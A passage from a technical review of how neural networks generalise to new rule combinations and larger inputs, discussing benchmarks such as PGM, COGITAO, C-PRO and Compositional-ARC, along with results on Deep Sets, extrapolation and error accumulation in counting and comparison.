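If these four quantities determine the error rate, training a network to improve them might improve transfer. Shang and colleagues tried this with SCL, using a training objective they call SNR loss:

minimise Σ exp(−SNR)

The sum runs over pairs of trained rules, so the pairs that are hardest to separate contribute most. They compared it with the standard objective, which rewards correct labels, and with prototypical loss, which pulls each row towards the average of the rows that follow the same rule.

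SCL chose wrongly on 16.2 percent of held-out trials with SNR loss, compared with 22.7 percent with prototypical loss. SNR loss did not differ significantly from the standard objective, although it gave the held-out rules higher dimensionality and less overlap. According to the theory's formula, something else must have offset these gains, most likely a weaker signal.

The new objective separated the trained rules almost perfectly but did much less to separate the unseen ones. The trained rules' average signal-to-noise ratio reached 9.66, at which the formula predicts practically no errors. The 16.2 percent error rate on unseen rules corresponds to a ratio of only about 1. This comparison is approximate, because averaging error rates isn't the same as averaging ratios, but the gap is large.

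Some unseen rules may stay distinct partly because each rule has its own label. The labels for "constant shape" and "constant size" are as different as those for any two unrelated rules, so they don't train the network to represent what the rules share. SCL's shared filters partly make up for this, which may be why it transferred best.

### When several tasks produce reusable features

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, studied tasks that overlap by design. In their main experiments, each input depends on five hidden variables, as a berry's appearance might depend on its colour and shape. They first scrambled the variables into a complicated code with about 190 dimensions. In this code, a classifier trained to judge one variable on half of the possible inputs did much worse on the other half, as if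 it had learned to tell red berries from blue ones only when they were round.

They then trained a network on several yes-or-no tasks at once. Each task divides the space of hidden variables in two with a randomly placed flat boundary, so the answer usually depends on several variables. In a simplified version of the network, the error for one input is

L = ½ Σ [sign(Ax) − W r(x)]ᵢ²

Here x contains the five variables, each row of A defines one task, r(x) is the network's internal representation, and W turns it into answers. The sum runs over the tasks. The error is small only if a weighted sum of the entries in r(x) can closely match the correct answer for each task. With P tasks and D variables (D is the number of variables, not the dimensionality of a cloud), those answers vary in approximately min(P, D) dimensions. A network trained on one task can therefore map all inputs onto a single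 line, while one trained on five or more has to represent all five variables.

The experimental results were consistent with this. After the network trained on eight tasks, a classifier that learned a new task on half of the inputs was more than 90 percent accurate on the other half. After nine tasks, a similar test could recover much of a variable's exact value, although the network had learned only yes-or-no answers. After ten, a classifier could learn a new task from a few examples almost as well as if it had received the five variables directly.

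The network needed 14 tasks instead of eight to reach 90 percent when each task applied to only part of the input space. Beyond a certain number, extra tasks added little because the network already represented all five variables.

Training on 15 tasks unrelated to the variables, by contrast, did not produce a strongly reusable representation of those variables. Johnston and Fusi made these tasks by dividing the space into a grid and assigning each cell to "yes" or "no" at random. The answer to one such task is little help in predicting the answer to another, so the network has no common structure to learn.

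Most of the reusable structure remained when the researchers combined 15 tasks of the original kind with more than 45 grid tasks, so the unrelated tasks did little harm here. But on CVR, training on the other 102 rules could reduce accuracy on the elementary colour rule to chance when examples were limited.

These results concern properties of a single input, not relations among shapes, and the new tasks depended on the same five variables as the trained ones.

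### More rules or better-chosen rules?

SimplifiedRPM cannot separate the effect of the number of training rules from the effect of which rules were chosen, because the networks always trained on 35 rules and the selection was always favourable. Every relation appeared with at least three of the four attributes, so any two relations shared at least two attributes. Separating the two effects requires training sets of the same size that contain different rules.

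In Johnston and Fusi's experiments, 15 tasks based on the hidden variables produced reusable features, while 15 random grid tasks did not, so the relevance of the tasks matters even when their number is the same.

Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts tested whether the way tasks overlap matters too in *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility* (2026). Their networks received an object with four features, such as colour and shape, each with two possible values. A two-part task token told the network which feature to judge and which of four "fingers" to answer with. Four features and four fingers make 16 tasks. The networks trained on some of these tasks and were tested on others without further training.

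The researchers describe a training set as a graph, with a point for each feature and each finger, and a line for each trained task. If a network has trained on "colour, index finger" and "shape, index finger", the index finger links colour to shape. A set is connected if a path along the lines joins every pair of points.

They compared a plain network with networks that use attention. In the gating version, the token sets multipliers on the features, so the network can reduce the influence of shape when the task is about colour. The other version instead joins the token's information to the features. The table gives accuracy on untrained tasks, where random guessing would score 12.5 percent.

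| Training set | Plain network | Networks with attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 tasks | 66 percent | 76 to 95 percent |
| 8 tasks, connected | 38 to 43 percent | 54 to 88 percent |
| 8 tasks, disconnected | 0 to 16 percent | 0 to 65 percent |

The large difference between connected and disconnected sets comes from a partly unfair comparison, because in one of the two disconnected sets no task appears to use the third or fourth finger. A network that has never used a finger can't be expected to answer with it, however well it has learned to separate features from responses.

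A better comparison uses only connected sets, which include every feature and every finger. With eight tasks, there are 17 such sets, not counting those that differ only by swapped labels. The gating network scored between 84 and 93 percent on these sets, so its best result with eight tasks was close to the 95 percent that attention reached with twelve. The other attention network scored between 53 and 73 percent and tended to be more accurate when the tasks were more closely linked. The correlation between its accuracy and the average number of steps from one point to another was −0.88.

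The plain network scored between 35 and 46 percent on the same 17 sets, and its scores were not reliably related to how closely the tasks were linked. It benefited much more from having twelve tasks. The gated network did nearly as well with eight well-chosen tasks as with twelve, while the plain network needed more of the possible combinations.

Zhang and colleagues also found that gating networks trained on 8 or 12 tasks kept information about the two parts of the task token, the feature and the finger, fairly separate. The separation was about equal for connected and disconnected sets, but accuracy on new combinations differed greatly between the two kinds of set. Separating the parts of a task was therefore not enough for the network to combine them correctly.

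## Can networks apply known rules in combinations they never saw?

Networks can sometimes apply known rules in new combinations, but their accuracy ranges from almost zero to almost perfect. They have done well when training covered most possible combinations, or when the rules kept changing during training. They have done worst when they had to perform a new sequence of steps after training on only a few sequences.

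### Procedurally Generated Matrices

In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) ran the first large test of whether networks can apply known rules in combinations they never saw. They built Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), a set of puzzles modeled on Raven's matrices. Each puzzle is a 3 by 3 grid of panels with the last one missing. The network picks the missing panel from eight candidates, so random guessing is right 12.5 percent of the time.

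A rule in PGM applies one of five relations to one attribute of either shapes or lines. For example, the number of shapes may increase along each row. There are 29 possible rules, and each puzzle follows one to four of them.

Barrett and colleagues trained their own network, WReN, on sets of 1.2 million puzzles, each leaving out something different. Each cell in the table gives two percentage scores, the first for puzzles like those in training and the second for the test puzzles.

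| Left out of training | Network gives only the answer | Network also names the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 63.0 / 62.6 | 77.2 / 76.9 |
| Every second value of colour and size | 79.0 / 64.4 | 92.3 / 67.4 |
| 40 of the 400 possible pairs of rules | 63.9 / 41.9 | 74.5 / 56.3 |
| 4 of the 20 possible pairs of attributes | 46.7 / 27.2 | 73.4 / 51.7 |
| 7 of the 29 rules | 63.4 / 19.0 | 80.0 / 20.1 |
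| All rules about the type of line | 59.5 / 14.4 | 78.1 / 16.4 |
| All rules about the colour of shapes | 59.1 / 12.5 | 85.2 / 13.0 |
| The upper half of the colour and size values | 69.3 / 17.2 | 93.6 / 15.5 |

The third and fourth rows cover new combinations of known rules. When a pair of rules was missing from training, each rule still appeared in training without the other. When a pair of attributes was missing, no training puzzle had rules about both attributes, whatever the relations were. WReN kept part of its accuracy in both cases. A ResNet given only the eight candidate answers scored 15.0 percent on the new pairs of rules, so clues in the answers alone cannot explain WReN's 41.9 percent.

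New rules were much harder, even though each combined a familiar relation with a familiar attribute. WReN scored only 19.0 percent. Shang and colleagues pointed out that the puzzles also contained familiar rules that could have helped.

### What naming the rules changed

For the last column, Barrett and colleagues trained WReN to output twelve yes-or-no labels as well as the answer. The labels record which objects, attributes and relations the puzzle's rules involve.

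Naming the rules also raised accuracy on familiar puzzles, so the chance-corrected score is a better measure of its effect on transfer. With naming, that score rose from 0.57 to 0.71 for new pairs of rules and from 0.43 to 0.64 for new pairs of attributes, but fell from 0.13 to 0.11 for new rules. Naming therefore helped the network recombine rules it knew but did not help it apply a relation to a new attribute.

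The labels may be part of the reason, because they do not record which relation goes with which attribute. A puzzle in which size follows a progression and colour follows OR has the same labels as one in which the two relations are swapped. A network can therefore get every label right without representing a relation separately from the attribute it applies to.

### Later networks on the same puzzles

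Accuracy on ordinary PGM puzzles soon rose. Jahrens and Martinetz (2020) reached 98.0 percent in *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks*, compared with 62.6 percent for WReN. But high accuracy on ordinary puzzles does not guarantee transfer. *Johnny* (2025) lists a network, Triple-CFN, that scored 97.8 percent on ordinary puzzles but only 44.5 percent on new pairs of rules, hardly better than WReN on the same test.

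Other networks have nearly solved the tests of new combinations. In *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025) report that their network, PoNG, scored 97.7 percent on new pairs of rules. The best network they list for new pairs of attributes, DRNet, scored 93.7 percent. When every second value of colour and size was missing from training, the best network scored 91.6 percent. The best scores in the remaining four tests are much lower: 48.8 percent for new rules, 30.1 for line type, 16.9 for shape colour and 39.3 for the upper half of the values.

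PoNG has several parallel paths, some of which process each row, or each pair of rows, with the same weights. It also learns to name the rules. Małkiński and Mańdziuk removed these features one at a time and tested the results on A-I-RAVEN, a related set of puzzles. In one A-I-RAVEN test, colour stays constant in every training puzzle and follows some other rule in every test puzzle. Removing the shared paths changed accuracy by less than two points in three of the four main tests and lowered it by 5.5 points in the fourth. Removing all training on rule names lowered it by 4 to 10 points. The naming method from 2018 still helps, and it helped more than the shared paths in these tests.

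PoNG scored 59 to 80 percent on A-I-RAVEN when one attribute followed an unfamiliar kind of rule, but only 32 to 45 percent when two did. With only one unfamiliar rule, the network may eliminate most wrong answers using the familiar rules for the other attributes.

### Carrying out a new sequence of steps

COGITAO, the grid task of Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues, asks a network to follow a sequence of task tokens and produce a whole grid. It has 28 transformations from ten families:

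- moving, rotating and mirroring an object
- cropping, padding, extending and duplicating it
- changing its colour, filling its holes and emptying its inside

Each composition experiment uses grids with two objects, three of the 28 transformations and 100,000 training samples. In the first setting, the network trains on the single transformations and on pairs of them, with one pair left out for the test. In the second, it trains only on pairs, again with one left out. In the third, it trains on single transformations and pairs and has to carry out sequences of three. (Other COGITAO experiments change the grid or the objects, for example by adding more objects.)

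Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues compared four networks of about a million weights each:

- an ordinary transformer, which treats every cell as a patch
- a grid transformer, which also receives each cell's row and column and the position of the object it belongs to
- a looped transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly and learns when to stop
- LLaDA, a language-model design that starts from a blank answer and fills in the cells over 32 rounds

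The looped transformer seems particularly suitable because it could in principle carry out one transformation per round. The table gives the percentage of grids each network got completely right, first for trained sequences and then for new ones.

| Network | Unseen pair, after single transformations and pairs | Unseen pair, after pairs only | Sequences of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer | 16.5 / 0.0 | 17.8 / 0.0 | 29.4 / 4.0 |
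| Grid transformer | 59.8 / 0.0 | 68.5 / 0.0 | 63.3 / 8.3 |
| Looped transformer | 81.0 / 0.1 | 79.0 / 0.1 | 82.0 / 7.2 |
| LLaDA | 44.9 / 0.0 | 46.2 / 0.0 | 84.1 / 7.8 |

Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues trained the grid transformer separately on ten transformations, one from each family, with 100,000 samples of each. It scored at least 99.4 percent on every one, so the individual transformations were not the problem.

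In four of the five experiments, the unseen pair was only partly new, because the networks had trained on the same two rules in the opposite order. For instance, they had learned to pad an object on the right and then change its colour, and in the test they had to change the colour first. They still got no grids right in those four experiments.

### How the networks fail

A network can fail by carrying out a trained task instead of the requested one. Suppose a network has learned to move objects up, rotate them and mirror them, and the tokens specify the unseen pair "move up, then rotate". The grid contains two horizontal bars, each three cells long. A network that only rotates them produces two upright bars one row too low. It gets 396 of the 400 cells right, but the grid counts as wrong.

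Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues call this stubbornness and measure it as the share of outputs that exactly match what some trained sequence would have produced. They trained the grid transformer four times on this experiment, using between 100,000 and a million samples, and the shares were 12, 17, 0 and 73 percent. Stubbornness therefore explains most of the errors in one run and few or none in the others.

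The other failure is that a network learns a sequence as a whole and cannot separate its steps. Suppose it has learned "move up, then rotate" and now has to move an object up, rotate it and mirror it. If it carries out the first two steps as a single operation, it never produces an intermediate grid to which it could apply the third. It may then move and rotate the object without mirroring it. In the four runs of this experiment, 31 to 61 percent of the answers matched a shorter, trained sequence.

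The length of the token sequence may also contribute to this failure. Every task has four token positions, and shorter sequences end in tokens meaning "no change". In training, the third position always held one of these tokens, so nothing required the network to learn to use that position. Training on most sequences of three and testing on the rest would show whether this matters.

Networks did better when every transformation was a move in some direction. The grid transformer got 30 to 51 percent of unseen pairs right, with no stubborn answers. On sequences of three moves, it got 8 to 30 percent right, and 74 to 89 percent of its answers counted as stubborn. In three of the four runs, these two figures add up to more than 100 percent, so some correct answers must have counted as stubborn. This can happen because moves can cancel out, so that moving up, right and down gives the same result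 as moving right.

### Combining rules in people and networks

In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) used the same task to study how people and networks handle new combinations of rules. The task, Concrete Permuted Rule Operations (C-PRO), combines one of four logical rules, one of four rules about what to attend to and one of four rules about which finger to use, giving 64 combinations. One might be "if both stimuli are red, press with the left index finger".

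After practising four combinations that together covered all twelve rules, people scored 87.7 percent on those four and 84.2 percent on the other 60. Guessing gives 25 percent. People did slightly better on new combinations that shared two rules with a practised one than on those that shared only one.

The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 128 units. They received the rules and stimuli as labels, so the results concern how networks combine rules without having to interpret images. Ito and colleagues first trained some networks on single rules, such as telling red from blue or matching "left index" to the correct output, and others on pairs of rules, such as one about what to attend to and one about which finger to use.

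| Earlier training | Accuracy before any full combination | Accuracy on new combinations after training on four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.3 percent | 28.8 percent |
| Single rules | 31.5 percent | 58.0 percent |
| Pairs of rules | 70.6 percent | 86.8 percent |

Training on single rules alone barely prepared a network for full combinations, but it doubled the network's accuracy on new combinations once the network had also trained on four full ones. Knowing the single rules seems to help mainly after a network has some experience combining them, which training on pairs provides directly. A network trained on both single rules and pairs scored 92.2 percent before it had seen any full combination.

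Ito and colleagues link these gains to the geometry of the networks' features. They subtracted the features for one combination of rules from those for another that differed only in the logical rule, such as "both" instead of "either". They repeated this with different accompanying rules and measured the angle between the resulting directions. If the directions are parallel, changing "both" to "either" has the same effect on the features whatever the other rules are, and the network can represent a new combination as a sum of familiar parts.

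During training on single rules and pairs, this measure rose with accuracy on the full task (correlation 0.88), but this does not show that one caused the other. Adding single rules to the training on pairs raised accuracy from 71 to 92 percent without significantly increasing the measure, so parallel directions are at most part of the explanation.

### A small network that combines transformations

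*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results than COGITAO on a similar grid task. Its main change was to use meta-learning, so that the network had to work out new rules in every training problem.

In one problem, objects of a certain shape rotate, objects of a certain colour move right, and objects that share the grid with a particular neighbour extend to the left. The network receives twelve examples, six with one of these transformations and six with two. It then has to produce the grid for an object that meets all three conditions. In the next problem, the same colour might indicate a reflection, so the network has to infer the rules from each problem's examples. The test problems use sets of three transformations that never occurred together in training.

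A network with 5.7 million weights got 78.3 percent of the test grids exactly right. It averaged 86.7 percent over four ways of dividing the problems into training and test sets. Its mistakes also differed from those in COGITAO. It rarely applied just one or two of the three transformations, and usually drew the wrong shape instead.

Average accuracy fell to 21.0 percent without the examples that had two transformations, but only to 75.3 percent without those that had one. So the network could extend pairs to triples but mostly failed to build triples from single transformations. In C-PRO, pairs of rules were also much better preparation than single rules.

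### Why the results differ so much

| Experiment | Combinations in training | What tells the network which rules apply | Answer | Accuracy on new combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGM, pairs of rules | 360 of 400 | The rest of the puzzle | One of eight panels | 41.9 percent in 2018, 97.7 in 2025 |
| COGITAO, unseen pair | Pairs of three transformations, except one | Tokens | A whole grid | At most 0.1 percent |
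| C-PRO, no earlier training | 4 of 64 | Labels for the rules | One of four fingers | 28.8 percent |
| C-PRO, no earlier training | 60 of 64 | Labels for the rules | One of four fingers | 96.0 percent |
| Compositional-ARC | Different rules in each of 82,908 problems | Twelve examples | A whole grid | 86.7 percent |

The two C-PRO results are the clearest evidence that the number of training combinations matters, because both use the same task and network. A network trained on four combinations can do well by memorising each one, but with 60, treating the rules separately is easier than memorising every combination.

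Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues increased COGITAO's training data tenfold, to a million samples, but accuracy on the unseen pair of transformations stayed between 0 and 0.1 percent. They conclude that the networks are structurally unable to combine transformations, which seems too strong because all the extra samples came from the same few combinations. COGITAO's 28 transformations allow 784 sequences of two, and training on several hundred of them would be a fairer test.

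Producing an exact grid is harder than choosing an answer, but strict scoring is not the main reason for the zero scores on COGITAO. Compositional-ARC also requires an exact grid, although its grids are a quarter of the size. When Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues scored only the cells occupied by objects, the networks in the tenfold experiment still got just 29 to 46 percent of them right on the unseen pair.

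The rules also combine in different ways. In PGM, each rule concerns its own attribute, so a network can check the rules separately and add up the evidence for each candidate. In COGITAO, the second transformation acts on the result of the first. A network can therefore combine rules very well in PGM without being able to apply two transformations in order.

A PGM puzzle shows its rules in the completed rows, and Compositional-ARC provides examples. COGITAO specifies each task only with a sequence of tokens. Because training includes so few sequences, the networks can learn each sequence as the name of a separate task. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues considered giving the networks an example of each task instead, but did not have the time or computing resources to try it.

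### Would larger models do better?

Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues found that network size made no noticeable difference within the range they could train. Networks with 25 million weights did no better on new sequences than networks with one million. Small networks trained from scratch may still be a poor guide to larger ones, and these were tiny compared with current language models, so the researchers also gave COGITAO tasks to five such models as text.

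Each prompt contained five worked examples and one grid to transform. Some prompts gave the transformations' real names, such as "translate up", and others used codes such as "t1", whose meaning the model had to infer from the examples. The two best models were Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The table gives their percentage scores, first with real names and then with codes.

| Sequence in the test | Gemini 3 Pro | o3 |
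| --- | --- | --- |
| A pair shown in the examples | 78 / 56 | 38 / 26 |
| An unseen pair | 28 / 36 | 8 / 16 |
| An unseen pair, when the examples show only pairs | 22 / 8 | 0 / 2 |
| A longer sequence | 48 / 30 | 12 / 26 |

The other three models got at most two of about 50 prompts right on any test with new sequences. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not solve COGITAO. The drop on new pairs supports this conclusion, but Gemini 3 Pro did far better than the small networks, which got almost no unseen pairs right. The objection is partly correct, because the small networks' near-zero scores overstate how hard the task is for a large model.

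These results are rough, because each score comes from about 50 prompts and could easily be off by ten points. Five examples may also be too few to show exactly what every transformation does, so some errors may not come from combining them. It is impossible to know which combinations the large models were trained on, so their advantage could come from more varied training data as much as from size.

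Size did not make up for a lack of suitable training on Compositional-ARC. Three older general models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, scored below 3 percent. o3-mini produced the correct grid 64 percent of the time when the examples showed the same three transformations together, but only 0.5 percent of the time when it had to combine them itself. A model with eight billion weights, specialised for grid puzzles, scored 0.7 percent at first. After further training on the examples in the test problems, it scored 78.2 percent, almost the same as the network with 5.7 million weights.

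No later method seems to have improved on COGITAO's composition scores, and apparently no one has published results for newer language models. The meta-learning used in Compositional-ARC is the most promising candidate, because it succeeded on a similar task with a smaller network than the largest ones that failed on COGITAO.

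## When should counting and comparison extend to more shapes?

A network can extend a rule learned from a few shapes to many only if it computes something that means the same thing for any number of shapes. A sum does this for counting. Comparison is harder because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of shapes, and misjudging one pair can change the answer. Containment depends less on the number of shapes than on how they are nested.

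### Why a sum can count and a mean cannot

Suppose a network turns every shape into the number 1 and adds up the results. Three shapes give 3 and nine shapes give 9, even if the training images never contained more than four. If the network takes the mean instead, it gets 1 both times. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks? (2018)* shows more generally that mean pooling cannot distinguish a collection of items from one with k copies of every item. The mean loses the count but keeps proportions, so it suits a question like "are half the shapes circles?"

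However, a mean over a fixed number of grid cells can keep the count. A convolutional network with an 8 by 8 final grid averages over 64 cells, most of them background. If each shape fills one cell, three shapes give a mean of 3/64 and nine give 9/64. The mean loses the count if the canvas grows with the number of shapes, because 12 shapes on 256 cells also give 3/64.

Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Transferring Transferability*, treat extending to larger inputs as a choice about which small inputs are equivalent to which large ones. An input can be enlarged by adding empty entries or by duplicating every entry. They prove that a network gives similar outputs for similar inputs of different sizes if it respects the chosen equivalence and its output changes continuously with the input. The right pooling depends on the rule, because a count should stay the same when empty entries are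 added, while a proportion should stay the same when every entry is duplicated. "Some pair matches" behaves like a count here, since duplicating every shape would create matches.

Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, showed how much a network can do with sums. Their design resembles a relation network but adds up single items instead of pairs:

answer = ρ( Σ φ(x) )

Here φ is the network that processes single items, and ρ is the network that processes the total. If there are only countably many possible items, every rule that ignores their order can take this form. The proof assigns each possible item a number c, and φ maps that item to 4⁻ᶜ. Each possible item then has its own base-4 digit in the total, so the total identifies the whole set and ρ can map it to the right answer.

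For items that vary continuously, Zaheer and colleagues proved this only for continuous rules on sets of a fixed size. *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations (2019)* states a version for sets of at most p items, in which φ outputs p numbers per item. According to *Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation for Graph Nets (2020)*, telling apart all collections of n real numbers takes at least n pooled values. Counting needs only one pooled value, but a network with a fixed number of them can't preserve all the information in sets as they grow.

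These theorems show that suitable functions φ and ρ exist, but not that training on small sets will find functions that also work on large ones.

### Turning the total into an answer

A network can compute the right total and still give the wrong answer, for instance if its labels stop at "five" and the image has six shapes. Adding a label for "six" doesn't help if no training image contains six shapes, because the label is wrong for every training image, so training lowers its score. A network with a single numerical output avoids this problem because it can output the total directly.

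Other questions require a network to do more than pass on the total. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied ordinary ReLU networks, whose units replace negative values with zero. It proved that their output approaches a straight line as the input moves away from zero in any direction. The proof covers two-layer networks trained with squared error, and assumes infinite width and infinitely small training steps. In experiments, networks of various depths and widths also became almost linear just outside the training range.

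This lets us predict which questions about a count will extend to more shapes. Suppose ρ is a network of this kind that receives the correct total, and its output continues in a straight line beyond its training range.

| Question | Shapes in training | Correct answer for larger numbers | Straight-line continuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How many shapes are there? | 1 to 6 | Rises by one each time | Correct |
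| Are there exactly four? | 1 to 6 | Always no | Correct if the score for "yes" is falling by six |
| Are there exactly four? | 1 to 4 | Always no | Wrong if the score for "yes" is still rising at four |
| Is the number odd? | 1 to 6 | Alternates | Eventually the same answer every time |

The rows about "exactly four" show that the training range can matter as much as the design. Training on images with five and six shapes teaches the network that its score should fall back when there are more than four shapes.

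A network whose predictions follow a straight line outside the training range can still get the slope wrong. In the same idealised setting, Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with enough data learns a linear function everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from zero. Counts are never negative, so they don't meet this condition, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a network will extend even a plain count, although a network can do so. In experiments, errors outside the training range were much larger when the training data covered only some directions.

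Xu and colleagues propose building the nonlinear steps into the network so that its trainable parts only have to learn linear ones. They tested this on graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The task was to find the largest number of lines at any point, which resembles finding the largest number of matches that any shape has. A network that only sums does not extrapolate well on this task, but one that takes a maximum at the end can. Their proof for the network with the maximum assumes that all points have the same features, that the network has one layer and trains in the idealised setting, and that the training graphs vary enough in their largest and smallest numbers of lines at a point.

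### Counting one shape at a time

People often count by pointing to each object and saying the next number word. In *Emerging Representations for Counting in a Neural Network Agent*, Sabathiel, McClelland and Solstad describe the principles that the psychologists Gelman and Gallistel identified in this procedure. Each object gets exactly one word, the words always come in the same order, and the last word gives the number of objects. The procedure also works for any kind of object.

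Sabathiel and colleagues trained a network to carry out these steps on a 4 by 4 grid. It moved a simulated hand to touch each object once and produced a number word at each touch. It also learned to count flashes, recite the number words and hand over a requested number of objects. The network received its previous output as an input, so it could use the last number word to choose the next. Some of its units responded differently depending on whether there was something to count, regardless of what kind of thing it was counting.

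Counting step by step is a good basis for extending to more objects, because the ninth step can use the same operation as the second. The network still couldn't count to ten, because its output words stopped at "nine". It would need more words, or a way to build them from existing ones, as "forty-one" is built from "forty" and "one".

Parity does not require new words. A network can keep one bit of memory and flip it at every pressed switch, which works for any number of switches. To do this from an image, it has to visit every switch once and stop after the last one. An error in either step can make the answer wrong even if the network flips the bit correctly.

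### How reading errors add up

A correct procedure still gives wrong answers if the network misreads the image. Suppose it reads each of n switches correctly with probability q, independently of the others. Count each correct reading as +1 and each misreading as −1. The product is +1 when the parity is right, because misreadings cancel in pairs, and −1 when it is wrong. The average product is (2q − 1)ⁿ, so the probability of a correct answer is

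(1 + (2q − 1)ⁿ) / 2

With q = 0.98, parity is right 83 percent of the time for 10 switches and 72 percent for 20, so accuracy falls substantially even though the rule itself is still correct.

This baseline works even when q is unknown. If accuracy is a for some number of switches, doubling that number squares 2a − 1. A network that scores 90 percent on 10 switches should score (1 + 0.8²)/2, or 82 percent, on 20. A much lower score means that something else has changed. For example, the switches may have become harder to read, or the network may have learned a procedure that only works for small numbers of switches.

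Zaheer and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits shows why such a baseline is useful. They trained networks to sum at most 10 digits and tested them on as many as 50. The best error rate for reading a single digit was about 1 percent, so the chance of misreading at least one of 50 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. This closely matched the sum-based network's error rate, so its addition had apparently extended to larger sets, and most of its errors probably came from misreading digits.

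### Checking every pair

An image with n shapes contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose a network applies the rule "some pair matches" by checking every pair, and wrongly reports a match for 1 percent of differing pairs, with independent errors. If all the shapes in an image differ, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99^(n(n − 1)/2). The table gives this chance and two effects of pooling.

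| Shapes | Pairs | All-different images misjudged | Mean with one perfect match | Sum with no match, if each pair scores 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6 | 6 percent | 0.167 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 45 | 36 percent | 0.022 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 190 | 85 percent | 0.005 | 3.80 |

A network trained on images with few shapes can do well in training even if its comparisons are too inaccurate for images with many. With a false-match rate of 0.1 percent per pair, it would misjudge only 0.6 percent of all-different images with four shapes, but 17 percent of those with twenty. To misjudge fewer than 5 percent of the images with twenty shapes, it would need a false-match rate below about 1 in 3,700 pairs.

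These figures are probably too pessimistic because they assume that errors are independent. If one badly drawn shape causes several false matches, the errors fall in fewer images. But adding shapes should still make the network more likely to wrongly output "match", so researchers should report accuracy separately for images with and without a match.

Comparison errors affect the rule "all the shapes match" much less, because the network can compare one shape with each of the others, which takes only n − 1 comparisons. If it misses 1 percent of true matches, it will wrongly reject about 3 percent of all-matching images with four shapes and 17 percent with twenty. Two rules that are equivalent for a pair of shapes can therefore have very different error rates on larger sets.

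Pooling can cause errors even when the comparisons are accurate. Suppose a perfect match scores 1 and every other pair scores 0. In images of four shapes, one match gives a mean of 1/6 over all pairs, so a network could learn to answer "match" when the mean exceeds 1/12. With ten shapes, one match gives a mean of 1/45, and the network would miss it.

A sum doesn't dilute the match, but small errors add up. If each differing pair scores 0.02 instead of 0, a threshold of 0.5 works well for four shapes. Ten different shapes form 45 pairs, so the total is 0.90 and the network wrongly reports a match. Taking the maximum avoids both problems, since the result is 1 with a match and 0.02 without one, however many shapes there are. It still gives the wrong answer if the network scores a differing pair as a clear match.

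### Designs that make comparison easy to learn

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, explain why some designs learn comparisons from fewer examples. They say a network is algorithmically aligned with a procedure if its parts can carry out the steps and each step is easy to learn. If the network has n trainable parts and part i must learn the function fᵢ, the alignment is measured by the smallest M for which

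n · max C(fᵢ) ≤ M

Here C(fᵢ) is the number of examples needed to learn fᵢ to a given accuracy with a given probability. A relation network is well aligned with comparison because it applies the same learned comparison to every pair of shapes. A plain network that receives all the shapes as one list must learn the comparison separately for each pair of positions.

Xu and colleagues prove that good alignment reduces the number of examples a network needs, under strong assumptions. The network's parts must train one after another, with correct labels for every intermediate step. Small changes in the training inputs must only slightly change what each part learns, and small changes in a part's input must only slightly change its output. The test images must come from the same distribution as the training images, and the number of objects must be bounded. The theorem therefore explains why a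 network learns a comparison efficiently, but not why the network would work on larger sets.

Adding up features of individual shapes is poorly suited to testing whether two shapes are identical. Suppose f(x) + f(y) is zero exactly when x and y match. Comparing x with itself gives 2f(x) = 0, so f must be zero for every shape. But then the sum is also zero for shapes that differ, so no such function exists.

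A network can get around this by doing more work after the sum. If a single number x describes each shape, the sum of squared differences over all pairs is

Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)² = n Σ xᵢ² − (Σ xᵢ)²

The sum of the squared differences between every pair of shapes is zero only if all the shapes match, and the network can calculate it from the number of shapes and two sums over them. Checking whether any pair matches is harder. One test is to multiply the squared differences together, since the product is zero if any pair matches. But the formula for calculating the product from sums gets more complicated with every extra shape, so a network that learns it for four shapes hasn't learned it for ten.

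Xu and colleagues tested their theory on sets of 25 objects, each described by a list of numbers. Networks had to give the colours of the two objects that were furthest apart. Deep Sets, which adds up features of single objects, got 21 percent right, while networks that compare pairs got more than 90 percent. Deep Sets scored 96 percent at finding the difference between the highest and lowest values, which doesn't require comparing every pair. Every set had 25 objects in both training and testing, so these results don't show whether the comparisons extend to larger sets.

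Learning a rule from sets of one size can also take far more data if the rule has to work at every larger size. In *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) describe a rule as a weighted sum of patterns, from properties of single items to interactions among many. They assume the true weights are the same at every size. If the contribution of patterns shrinks slowly as they get more complicated, the error at the training size falls as a power of the number of examples, but the error across all larger sizes falls only as a power of the logarithm of that number.

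Suppose the error is proportional to 1/√N at the training size and to 1/log N across sizes, where N is the number of examples. Halving the error then takes four times as many examples at the training size, but N² examples across sizes, so 1,000 becomes a million. This large difference disappears if the contribution of complicated patterns shrinks fast enough. Counting is a favourable case because a count depends on shapes one at a time. Parity doesn't seem to fit either condition, because it depends on every switch at once, however many there are.

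### When attention is spread over more items

A network that uses attention has to select a shape before it can compare it. Attention weights sum to one, so adding shapes can take weight away from the right one. If the target's score is higher than every other item's by a, and the others all score the same, its softmax weight among n items is

w = eᵃ / (eᵃ + n − 1)

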